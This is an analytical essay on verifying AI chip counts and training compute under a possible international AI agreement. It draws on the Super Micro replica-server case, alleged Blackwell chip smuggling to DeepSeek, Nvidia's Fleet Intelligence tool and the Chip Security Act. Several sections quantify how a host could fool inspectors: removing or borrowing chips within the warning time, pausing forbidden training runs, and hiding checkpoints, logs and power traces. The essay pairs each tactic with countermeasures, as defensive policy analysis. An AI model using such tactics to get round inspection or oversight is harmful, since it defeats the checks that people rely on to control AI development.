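After Super Micro's auditor, EY, resigned in 2024, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Court records indicate that the alleged scheme was under way at the time (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). If one transaction in ten had been false, a random sample of 11 would have had a 69 per cent chance of including at least one false transaction,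 and the reviewer would still have had to recognise that its paperwork was false.

#### Better tests

The replicas did not work, so the simplest test would have been to switch one on. The inspector could then read the identification numbers stored in the chips, rather than the one on a sticker, and have the chips do a calculation whose answer the host could not have prepared. To stop the host from sending the problem to a real server elsewhere, the inspector would remove every network connection except the one to the inspector's laptop.

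Running a large AI server in a warehouse is awkward because it needs a strong power supply and cooling. But if most of the stock were fake, the inspector would need to set up only one or two machines. Opening the case would be quicker, though a better replica might contain broken or obsolete chips that look right.

Tamper-proof tags like those UNSCOM used in Iraq would also have made the label swap harder, since a hair dryer can loosen an ordinary sticker without tearing it. A manufacturer could attach such tags to the chips or circuit boards at the factory. Close-up photographs would be cheaper. If the auditors in August had photographed the scratches and screws on particular machines, the Commerce officer could have looked for the same machines under different serial numbers in December.

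### From a warehouse to a running data centre

The visits to Company-1 were checks on stored goods. A company audit of this kind checks whether the customer has what it bought and is the real user. The auditor works for the seller, which profits from further sales to that customer. The Commerce officer had no stake in the sales but was allegedly shown the same replicas. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* argues that US export controls rely almost entirely on what buyers declare and on the compliance of each company in the supply chain.

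Treaty inspectors would work for an international body or a rival government, so a host would find it harder to choose friendly inspectors. They could also negotiate their rights in advance, including the right to pick servers and run tests. However, a state host would have more resources than a few smugglers. Its security services could guard the building and control the camera footage, and its courts would not offer a deal to the person who had moved the labels.

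Hardware is easier to test in a running data centre. Inspectors would not need to find a power supply, and they could detect a rack of replicas because it would draw no electricity and send no traffic. A host could install heaters to use the power and cheap computers to generate the traffic, but neither could do the missing chips' calculations at the same speed. Inspectors would have difficulty getting permission, because running a test interrupts the host's work and the host may fear that the inspectors' software will copy its model weights. The two sides could agree to clear a server's memory before each test, provided the inspectors had already secured any records they needed from it.

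Inspectors would also have to decide what kind of deception to look for, because a host might want to appear to have more chips than it did, or fewer. Company-1 allegedly needed replicas because it was supposed to possess servers that had gone to China. A host under an AI agreement would have the same need if it had moved declared chips to a secret site. If the agreement capped the number of chips, replicas would count against the host's limit, so it would do better to hide real chips or label powerful ones as a weaker, permitted model. Switching on a sample of servers would expose mislabelled chips only if inspectors also checked each chip's model, since the host could slow a powerful chip down to match a weaker one. Even a perfect test would show only that the chips were there that day, since the host could remove them after the visit.

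## Moving real chips in and out of a declared site

In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news outlet, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. According to six people with knowledge of the matter, the smugglers first sent the chips to data centres in countries that could legally buy them, then dismantled the servers and brought them into China in pieces. Anyone who inspected those data centres before the smugglers dismantled the servers would have seen real, working chips, unlike the replicas in the Super Micro case.

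Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes the alleged method in more detail. Shell companies in Southeast Asia bought enough servers to fill a data centre and set them up to specification. Contractors for the server manufacturers came to check that the installation worked and complied with export rules. After they left, smugglers took the data centre apart rack by rack and carried the servers across the border in suitcases. A complete eight-chip server weighs about 140 kilograms, so the suitcases presumably held parts.

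The inspectors in these accounts worked for companies, not governments. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) says these companies develop server equipment, and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* says that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the machines. An installer checks that the equipment works and has little reason to return a month later to see if it is still there.

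Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it would pursue any tip.

### What has come out since

Officials and researchers have since supported the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. The story of the dismantled data centres still rests on The Information's unnamed sources.

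In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek Shuts Out Nvidia from V4 Model, Gives Huawei Weeks-Long Head Start* (2026) adds that the Trump administration said the training took place at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

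Evidence from the models themselves followed in November. *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* (Barik) describes how a research organisation called Unemployment Labs examined the published weights of Chinese models. Before training starts, developers fill a model with initial values, and the type of chip that generates them leaves a faint pattern that partly survives training. The method identified the right hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, and it matched two versions of DeepSeek's V4 model to Blackwell chips. But the chips that generated the initial values may not have done the training, and the pattern can't show which country they were in.

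The larger DeepSeek version, V4-Pro, matched a type of Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72. The Information's sources had said that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to carry. DeepSeek may therefore have had another source of chips, or used some that stayed abroad.

Customs records point to smuggling on a larger scale. Barik reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed trade between April 2024 and June 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $600 million of server exports to China. The two countries counted similar quantities, so somebody may have declared expensive AI servers as ordinary computers. Epoch AI cautioned that the figures alone did not prove this.

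Reporters have traced one small group of servers individually. Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company, bought 22 Dell servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and the servers reportedly ended up in Shanghai. Bloomberg checked their serial numbers with a person familiar with the original sale, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and it is still not known how the servers got to Shanghai.

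On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China, according to a congressman who attended the closed session (The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026)). Huang said that, as far as he knew, a Singapore company called Megaspeed had not diverted any. He had earlier said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*), but even a correct count can't show where the chips went afterwards. US officials made their own on-site check of Megaspeed in June 2025 and have since opened a criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* mentions no charges, and the company denies wrongdoing.

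### Surplus chips, missing chips and borrowed chips

If a host under an AI agreement had more chips than it had declared, it could remove the surplus before a count and bring it back later. If it had declared its chips honestly, it could wait until after the count and then send some of them to a secret site, much as the smugglers allegedly did. It could then fill the gap at the next count by borrowing chips from another site for a few days.

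The host has to remove a surplus, or bring in borrowed chips, within the warning time, but it can remove declared chips at any time between visits.

### Moving 10,000 chips

Suppose a host wants to move 10,000 chips, housed in either 1,250 eight-chip servers or about 139 racks of 72 chips each. The weights below are approximate figures for Blackwell equipment. The truckloads and working times are assumptions, and a practised crew might do better.

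| | Eight-chip servers | 72-chip racks |
|---|---|---|
| Number to move | 1,250 | 139 |
| Weight of each | 140 kg | 1.4 tonnes |
| Total weight | 175 tonnes | 195 tonnes |
| Trucks | 25, carrying 50 servers each | 12, carrying up to 12 racks each |
| Time to remove one | 30 minutes for 3 people | 2 hours for 4 people |
| Labour to remove all | About 1,900 person-hours | About 1,100 person-hours |
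| Labour to reinstall all | About 5,600 person-hours | About 3,300 person-hours |

Many eight-chip servers are cooled by air. To remove one, a crew shuts it down, unplugs its power and network cables, and slides it onto a lift, since it is too heavy to carry safely. A 72-chip rack is cooled by liquid, so the crew also has to close valves, disconnect the coolant hoses and, before a long journey, drain the rack. The rack can then leave in one piece, with its internal wiring in place, if the floors and lifts can bear the weight.

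The table assumes that reinstalling servers takes three times as long as removing them, because crews have to put thousands of network cables back in the right places. With 50 teams of three, the host could remove the 1,250 servers in 12.5 hours and reinstall them in 37.5. That pace is fast but not implausible. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had started training on its 100,000-chip cluster 19 days after the first rack arrived. If all the chips were running by then, that would be about two days for every 10,000 chips.

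If removing the chips took half a day, the inspection two days, reinstalling them a day and a half and testing them a day, they would be idle for about five days, or 1.2 million chip-hours. With four inspections a year, the host would lose between 5 and 6 per cent of those chips' computing time. A host that badly wanted the extra capacity would probably accept this loss.

Hiding the work would be harder. Twenty-five trucks would have to leave and later return, and 150 people would know that they had emptied a data centre just before an inspection. At roughly 10 kilowatts per server, the site's electricity use would also fall by 12.5 megawatts, plus whatever the cooling had used. The electricity company's records would show the drop, though an operator could blame it on maintenance.

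#### How much warning is enough

If each team needs half an hour per server and the last truck needs an hour to load and leave, then m teams with W hours of warning can remove:

chips removed = 8 × m × (W − 1) / 0.5 = 16 × m × (W − 1)

| Warning time | 5 teams (15 people at a time) | 50 teams (150 people at a time) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80 chips | 800 chips |
| 6 hours | 400 chips | 4,000 chips |
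| 24 hours | 1,840 chips | All 10,000 |
| 7 days | All 10,000 | All 10,000 |

These figures assume the crews and trucks are already waiting. A host with a week's warning could hire ordinary movers and work in shifts. With a day's warning it would need a large crew on call, and with two hours it would have to leave most of the chips in place. A surplus of a few hundred chips would be much easier to hide, but would add less to a training run.

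Borrowing chips takes longer if inspectors insist on seeing them run. With 50 teams at each site and a two-hour drive between the sites, the host would need about two days, even if it started reinstalling servers while it was removing others. If inspectors only read the labels on servers in racks, the host could leave out most of the cabling and might finish within a day.

### Catching a surplus on its way out

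Short notice helps against this tactic, but only if the host can't use the time between the announcement and the inspectors' entry. As in Iraq, inspectors would have to watch every exit first. They would also need the right to stop and open trucks.

Instead of trucking the surplus servers away, a host could move them to an office or another hall on the same site, where it could fetch them back more quickly. Inspectors who could enter only the declared hall would miss them, so this countermeasure depends on access to the whole site.

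Inspectors can't put seals on chips they have never seen, so to detect a hidden surplus they would need records from outside the site, such as the manufacturer's sales records or the electricity company's readings. If Nvidia had sold the host 30,000 chips and the host had declared 20,000 across all its sites, inspectors could ask about the other 10,000 without having to visit while those chips were on site.

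### Keeping counted chips in place

After a count, the host could remove 10,000 chips over 90 days by taking out just 14 servers a day. A day's servers would weigh about 2 tonnes and fit in one small truck. The truck would look normal because data centres regularly send broken equipment away for repair.

Inspectors could make this harder by sealing the rack doors, or the bolts that hold each server in its rack, so that nobody could remove a server without leaving a mark. As with the tags on Iraq's missiles, the host could not undo the damage to a seal when it heard that inspectors were coming. With four eight-chip servers in each rack, the 10,000 chips would fill about 313 racks, so the number of seals would be manageable.

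The host would need to open some of the sealed servers for repairs. In a cluster of this size parts fail often, perhaps every day, and making technicians wait for an inspector would waste a lot of computing time. The host could break a seal in front of a camera, record which server it had opened and keep the removed parts for the next visit. Inspectors would then compare the broken seals with the repair records. A host might exaggerate its repairs, so the agreement could also require it to replace every server it sends away or document the server's return.

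Cameras at the loading doors would show how much equipment had left. They would also be easier for a host to accept than cameras inside the halls, which might record screens or the layout of a secret cluster. But the footage has to reach the inspectorate in a form the host can't alter, and a camera that fails for a night may miss several truckloads. If a camera did fail, seals on the racks would still show that someone had opened them.

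A return visit soon after the first would be cheap and would catch a host that moved chips as soon as the inspectors left. It would have worked against the alleged Southeast Asian scheme, which depended on the contractors treating one successful inspection as final.

### Borrowing and simultaneous inspections

A state that has diverted nuclear material from one facility could likewise hide the loss by borrowing the same kind of material from another while inspectors check the first. The IAEA counters this by inspecting the facilities simultaneously, or by sealing the material at one facility until it has checked the others.

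Simultaneous inspections of AI chips would have to cover nearly all of a host's sites if the host had time to prepare. Suppose a host declares five sites with 10,000 chips each but has moved 10,000 of the chips to a secret site, leaving 40,000. If inspectors announce visits to four of the five sites, the host can fill all four by emptying the fifth. Inspectors would find the shortfall only by counting all five at once. If a fraction g of the declared chips is missing, inspectors have to cover more than 1 − g of the declared total at the same time, so a missing 5 per cent would require them to cover more than 95 per cent.

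If inspectors came without warning, the host could not move chips between sites first, and a visit to the one depleted site would be enough to reveal the shortage. Inspectors who picked two of the five sites at random would visit the depleted one 40 per cent of the time.

Simultaneous inspections don't have to start in the same minute, but the gap between them has to be short. If the host had 50 teams at each site and the sites were a two-hour drive apart, it could borrow about 5,000 chips and get them running in a one-day gap. Removing, driving over and reinstalling even the first server would take about four hours, so a shorter gap would leave no time to get borrowed chips running. Sealing each site after its count would make a longer gap safe and require fewer inspectors, because a team of inspectors could go from site to site knowing that the chips it had already counted were still in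 place.

Reliable identification numbers would also help. If inspectors at the depleted site read the numbers stored in the borrowed chips, they would find numbers from the lending site instead of those on the depleted site's inventory. Borrowing is mainly a threat where inspectors count machines without identifying them, or trust labels that the host can swap.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

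If chips could reliably report their location, inspectors could detect a removal without visiting the site. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool does some of this. The company announced it in December 2025 as software that customers install to monitor their own chips.

CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* describes how Nvidia can estimate a chip's location. Each data-centre chip carries a digital certificate from the factory. Software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, and the chip signs them with its certificate. Nvidia's servers check the signature to identify the chip and use the network delay to estimate its location.

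Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip answers a message after a time t, its distance from the sender is at most:

d = 200,000 × t / 2

A response within 2 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore and could not pass as a local one. But if a host moved its chips to a secret site 20 kilometres away, the round trip would take only about 0.2 milliseconds longer, which ordinary network delays could hide. The method is therefore better suited to export controls, which mostly concern countries, than to an AI agreement that depends on which building the chips are in.

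A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond. Inspectors would have to ask for an explanation each time this happened, and broken servers would cause many false alarms. Tee and Happel also warn, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the secret key it uses to prove its identity. A computer at the declared site could then use the stolen keys to respond for chips that had left. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable peculiarities of its hardware instead, and in small-scale tests their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. A host would have physical access to every chip and months to work on the keys, so the method would need much larger tests in which people try to fool it.

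#### Nvidia's requirements in late 2026

Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers for most of 2026. Nvidia then began to require it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers to check that its products were still there.

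TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures for customers that refuse the software or switch it off. Nvidia could refuse to sell them more chips, but that would not bring back the ones already delivered.

An AI inspectorate would also struggle to rely on Fleet Intelligence because it sends its readings to an American company that cooperates with the US government. China would be unlikely to accept these readings as neutral evidence about its own data centres, and the tool does not cover chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers. Both sides would need to be able to examine and trust any replacement.

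### Chip-location legislation in the United States

Eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would have required manufacturers to equip chips with technology to verify their location before exporting them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Reports differ on how strict the bill is. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which follows a congressional press release, says it mandates location verification. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, it does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

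The committee's text supports the second reading. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that would let the Commerce Department choose whether the required "chip security mechanism" is software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the auditors came. The criticism is fair, because a company that could predict an audit could still remove surplus chips or borrow chips beforehand.

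Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. Commerce would have a year after the law took effect to require any mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to impose them.

The chip industry objects for other reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It complains that the industry wants proof that the technology works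 worldwide but opposes the deployment that could provide that proof. A prototype shows that the software can run, but not that it would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman objects that an American tracking requirement would lead buyers of AI chips to turn to Chinese suppliers. He recalls voting in 1998 for strict export rules on American satellites. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the rules. If chip buyers did switch, the tracking requirement would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

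In mid-November 2026 Congress was still considering adding the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, whose final text was due in December. Congress passes this law almost every year, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its prospects uncertain after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before each chip could connect.

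The committee's version would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because treaty inspectors could use the records later. Inspectors could compare the records with a host's declaration to look for surplus chips, though the records would leave out every chip that stayed in the United States.

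## Pausing a training run around a visit

A host can pause a forbidden training run with only a few typed commands, leaving every chip in its rack. Emptying the data centre of chips would take trucks, crews and at least several hours.

### Why a run can stop and resume

Developers save checkpoints because hardware fails. In a large run the chips work in step, so one broken chip usually halts the whole job, and without a saved copy the developer would have to start again. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips.

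Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the routine on a cluster of 504 Nvidia chips that Lablup, a Korean software company, helped to run. Developers used the cluster in late 2025 to train Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion weights. For most of the run, the system saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours. Each save took an estimated 18 seconds, or about 30 in later phases. Loading the checkpoint and the training data for a restart took a median of 31 minutes. Operators who deliberately stopped the run just after a save lost only three to six minutes of progress, while an unexpected failure could erase two or three hours.

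Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives failure figures for Meta's more recent jobs, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives them for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

| Account | Training job | Chips | Average time between stops |
|---|---|---|---|
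| Lablup | Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours |
| Wan and colleagues | A ten-day period at ByteDance | 1,000 | 9 hours |
| Meta's 2024 report | Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 3 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | A later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours, at eight chips per server |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Meta's estimate for its largest clusters | 100,000 | 18 minutes |

Some of these stops were deliberate. ByteDance's engineers often halt a run to change its code or data, and such manual restarts made up 17.3 per cent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted over three months. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes software for keeping jobs going through interruptions, separates scheduled maintenance from sudden failures because operators know about it in advance. A host that knew the date of an inspection could schedule maintenance for the same day, so an inspector could infer very little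 from the stop alone.

Long stops are harder to explain. One ByteDance job on 9,600 chips spent 97 per cent of three months on productive training, so it lost less than three days in total. A cluster that stopped for three days at a time would look unusual by comparison.

### What a pause costs

Suppose a forbidden run needs 90 days of computing, and inspectors announce three visits during it. The host stops the run the evening before each visit and resumes when it is sure the inspectors have left, losing three days each time. The run then takes 99 days instead of 90, a delay of 10 per cent. In general:

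delay = v × d / T

Here v is the number of visits, d is the number of days lost to each and T is the length of the run without visits. Saving and reloading add perhaps half an hour per visit, so almost all of the lost time is spent waiting for the inspectors to leave. The chips can do permitted work in the meantime, so the delay doesn't necessarily cost the host money. A host in a close race with a rival might mind losing nine days, but would be very unlikely to give up the run to avoid the delay.

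Longer visits would delay the run more. Inspections of medicine factories by the US Food and Drug Administration can last two weeks or more, according to *The management of good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections*, a review of the evidence on such visits. Three two-week visits would stop the 90-day run for 42 days, a delay of 47 per cent. If visits lasted only four hours each, and the host lost another hour and a half each time to lost progress and reloading, ten of them would delay the run by 55 hours, or 2.5 per cent.

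The host also risks a failed restart. On the Solar Open cluster, only 13 of the 104 sessions that operators started by hand reached training. Many of those attempts followed a fault that nobody had yet fixed. A host that paused a healthy cluster should therefore do better, but it could not count on resuming immediately.

#### Pausing only part of a run

Meta has developed a training method that reduces the time lost to failures and would do the same for pauses. Salpekar and colleagues divide a run into 10 to 20 replicas. Each replica is a group of thousands of chips that holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a share of the data, and the groups combine their results after every step. If a chip fails, only its replica drops out. The others continue training, and the missing replica later rejoins by copying the current state from one of them. In a test on about 98,000 chips, this cut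 the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. Experiments with 256 chips showed no significant harm to the finished model.

A cluster of this size spans several buildings, and Meta's design places different replicas in different buildings. A host could therefore drop only the replica in the building inspectors were visiting. With 20 replicas, the host would lose 5 per cent of its output during a three-day visit, equivalent to 3.6 hours of training. To prevent this, inspectors would have to enter all the buildings at once or monitor the network links between them.

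### Visits without warning

If inspectors come without warning, the host has to guess when to pause training. Suppose it trains on 60 per cent of days, and inspectors make three visits on days chosen at random. Each visit has a 40 per cent chance of falling on a day without training, so the chance that at least one falls on a training day is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent.

That figure assumes that inspectors recognise training when they see it and that the host does not manage to stop the run first. Let f be the share of days on which the site trains, s the chance that inspectors recognise training in progress, and a the chance that the host stops it before they reach the equipment. The chance of catching it in v visits is then:

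P = 1 − (1 − f × s × (1 − a))ᵛ

| Chance that the host stops in time | Inspectors always recognise training | Inspectors recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 66% |
| 50% | 66% | 39% |
| 90% | 17% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Whether a pause works depends mainly on whether the host gets more warning than it needs to stop the run. At Solar Open's speed, saving a final checkpoint takes about half a minute. The host could also kill the job without saving. Meta's system normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so a sudden stop would lose at most 33 minutes of progress.

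After stopping the run, the host has to clear the chips' memory, deal with the recent logs and start some permitted work. A prepared team could probably do this within an hour or two. Iraq often had two or three hours' warning from the inspectors' drive out of Baghdad. Even if a visit stays secret until inspectors reach the gate, the host can stop the run while they walk to the racks, but it won't have time to finish the other steps.

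#### Catching the stop itself

Surprise visits could still expose a paused run if inspectors had an independent record of when it stopped. Suppose they can read a power meter that the host does not control, and it shows a sharp drop within ten minutes of their arrival at the gate. On a cluster that fails every three hours, an ordinary failure has about a 5 per cent chance of falling in any particular ten minutes. The chance of this happening by coincidence on all of three surprise visits is about one in 6,000.

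On a cluster that fails every 18 minutes, the chance of three coincidences would be about 8 per cent, which is too high to justify an accusation. The length of the stop would be better evidence there. Meta's engineers need up to ten minutes to recover from a failure at that scale, but a host hiding a run has to keep it stopped until the inspectors leave.

An agreement could make such evidence easier to use by requiring hosts to register planned maintenance in advance. It could also forbid hosts from stopping or starting any large job once inspectors have announced themselves, and treat a breach of that rule as a violation in its own right.

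### How firms and cities respond to a known schedule

Studies of ordinary regulation offer some evidence on how people behave when they know the inspection dates. The closest parallel to a paused training run comes from air pollution regulation in the United States.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to check whether each county meets the national limits on airborne particles. Many sites take a sample only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. Daily sampling would cost $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, according to the agency's 1993 figures.

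Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, investigated whether the air got worse on the five days of each six-day cycle when the ground monitors were not sampling. The study used satellite measurements of particles around the sites from 2001 to 2013. Weekly patterns could not explain a difference, because the sampling day falls on every day of the week in turn.

The satellite detected 1.6 per cent less pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap rose to more than 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished after a period of clean air. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared where the EPA had retired a monitor.

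Local governments may have helped. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to cut pollution for a short time. The gaps also tended to be large in places with many wood product manufacturers. That industry pollutes heavily and often runs below full capacity, so it may be easier for manufacturers to cut back for a day.

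The satellite passed over once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measured all the air above a square 10 kilometres wide. Zou could therefore show that an area's pollution differed on monitored days, but not which factories were responsible. The percentages are a poor guide to data centres, because a host can stop a training run completely, while a city cannot switch off most of its pollution for a day. But the incentive is similar, and so is the remedy. Zou detected the gap with an instrument that kept measuring when the official monitors did not, and an independent power meter could do the same at a data centre.

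#### Drug factories in India and food plants in Finland

The FDA inspects foreign factories that make medicines for the American market. Manufacturers typically get four to six weeks' notice, according to the review of factory visits. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has questioned whether the FDA's foreign inspections are equivalent to its domestic ones, partly because the FDA generally announces foreign inspections in advance and may rely on the factory for translators.

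Congress told the FDA to try short, unannounced visits in India and then in China. The visits in India were under way by April 2022, but local COVID-19 restrictions kept the programme from operating in China. RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* describes the Indian visits as a resumption. According to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022), the agency had previously avoided surprise visits abroad because transport was unreliable in remote areas and inspectors needed escorts in restricted economic zones. A data centre inside a military or security zone would pose the same problem, because asking for an escort warns the host.

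GAO reported that the FDA planned its pilots to evaluate the effect of arriving unannounced. A Finnish study of food producers, *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, reports that inspectors gave the top grade, A, on 50.6 per cent of announced visits and 37.8 per cent of unannounced ones. They gave a C on 6.5 per cent of announced visits and 16.2 per cent of unannounced ones.

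The largest differences were in things staff can fix quickly. Inspectors gave hygiene in storage areas one of the two lowest grades on 5 per cent of unannounced visits and 0.6 per cent of announced ones. There were also large differences in whether staff wore proper work clothes and whether the business displayed its last inspection report.

Surprise may not explain the whole gap, since inspectors might have been more likely to surprise the businesses they trusted least. And dairy plants did slightly better on unannounced visits. Still, the pattern suggests that advance notice matters most for problems that are easy to fix before an inspection and easy to let recur afterwards. A training run, which can be paused before a visit and resumed later, fits that description better than dirty shelves do.

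### What a pause leaves behind

Pausing a run hides it from people in the building that day. The weeks of training before the visit have already used electricity and created files, and the host has to hide or explain both.

#### Electricity

The earlier example of a 29-day run on 10,000 chips would use about 8,700 megawatt-hours at 10 kilowatts per server, not counting cooling. Pausing the run for three days wouldn't remove any of that from the meter reading. If the host declared that the chips had been idle, a single electricity bill could disprove it.

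The host could instead declare permitted work that would account for the electricity. It could also run permitted jobs or pointless calculations during the visit to keep power use from dropping. To catch this, inspectors would need compute accounting. Baker and colleagues suggest using power sensors to estimate how much computing a cluster has done, and repeating parts of the declared jobs to check that they were real.

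The weak point is estimating computing from electricity use. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. A host could also exaggerate how much power its permitted jobs needed and use the difference for training. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem because inspectors cannot yet reliably predict how much power a given job should use on a given cluster.

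More frequent readings would give inspectors more information. On the Solar Open cluster, the chips were more than 99 per cent busy except for a brief dip every 2 hours and 13 minutes, when the system saved a checkpoint. Each dip coincided with a burst of traffic to the storage system. Lablup used these bursts to identify 523 checkpoints over 55 days without reading the files. Inspectors with similar readings could see when a training run probably started, paused and resumed.

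Inspectors would need their own sensors inside the site, because a meter that reports every half hour would average out an 18-second dip in power use. A host that knew about the sensors could change how it saved checkpoints. ByteDance's system, for example, saves in the background after every step and slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be hard to tell from measurements like power use what chips are doing if a state were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code, which would let inspectors learn what each kind of job looks like in the readings.

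#### Gaps in the records

Operators of large clusters collect a lot of data to find out why runs fail. Solar Open's operators recorded about 750 kinds of measurement from every server every 30 seconds, which came to about 126 gigabytes in 55 days. Five organisations shared the data, including the developer, the cloud operator and the storage supplier.

A host could delete its records of a forbidden run, but it would then have to explain the gap. If several companies held copies, the host would have to get all of them to delete their records for the same days. A government could order domestic companies to do this, though each order would create more witnesses. It would have less power over a foreign supplier with its own copy.

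Inspectors could also check whether the gaps follow a pattern. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether American air-pollution monitors, which local agencies operate themselves, missed samples more often when the air was likely to be bad. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas.

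An AI inspectorate could compare the dates of missing logs with the dates of its visits. One gap close to a visit would be weak evidence of concealment, since failures in monitoring software also cause gaps. If most of a site's gaps fell in the days around visits, the host would have to explain why. The method needs many visits or many sites, so it would be of little use in the first year of an agreement.

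#### Stored checkpoints

To resume a run, the host has to keep at least one checkpoint somewhere during the visit. A Solar Open checkpoint took up about 1.3 terabytes, while the finished model would need only about 0.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Much of the difference is optimiser state, the running figures that the training software uses to decide how to adjust each weight. Checkpoints usually also record how much of the training data the run has used. Serving a model to users requires neither, so an inspector who found an undeclared file containing them would have strong evidence of training and a rough idea of how far it had progressed.

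Inspectors would have difficulty finding the checkpoint file. A 1.3-terabyte checkpoint fits on one ordinary drive, and the host could send it to another site in under two minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The host could also encrypt it and leave it among thousands of other encrypted files.

Older checkpoints leave a larger trace. The data stored on the Solar Open cluster grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints. A host could avoid this growth by keeping only the latest checkpoint, but it could not then return to an earlier point if the training went wrong. Deleting old checkpoints would still leave some evidence, because solid-state drives normally keep a running total of the data written to them.

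### Saving snapshots from the chips

These traces are indirect, and a careful host could explain many of them away. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct method, in which the chips themselves would store evidence of what they had trained. Wasil and colleagues cite his work as the basis for the activity logs they want inspectors to examine.

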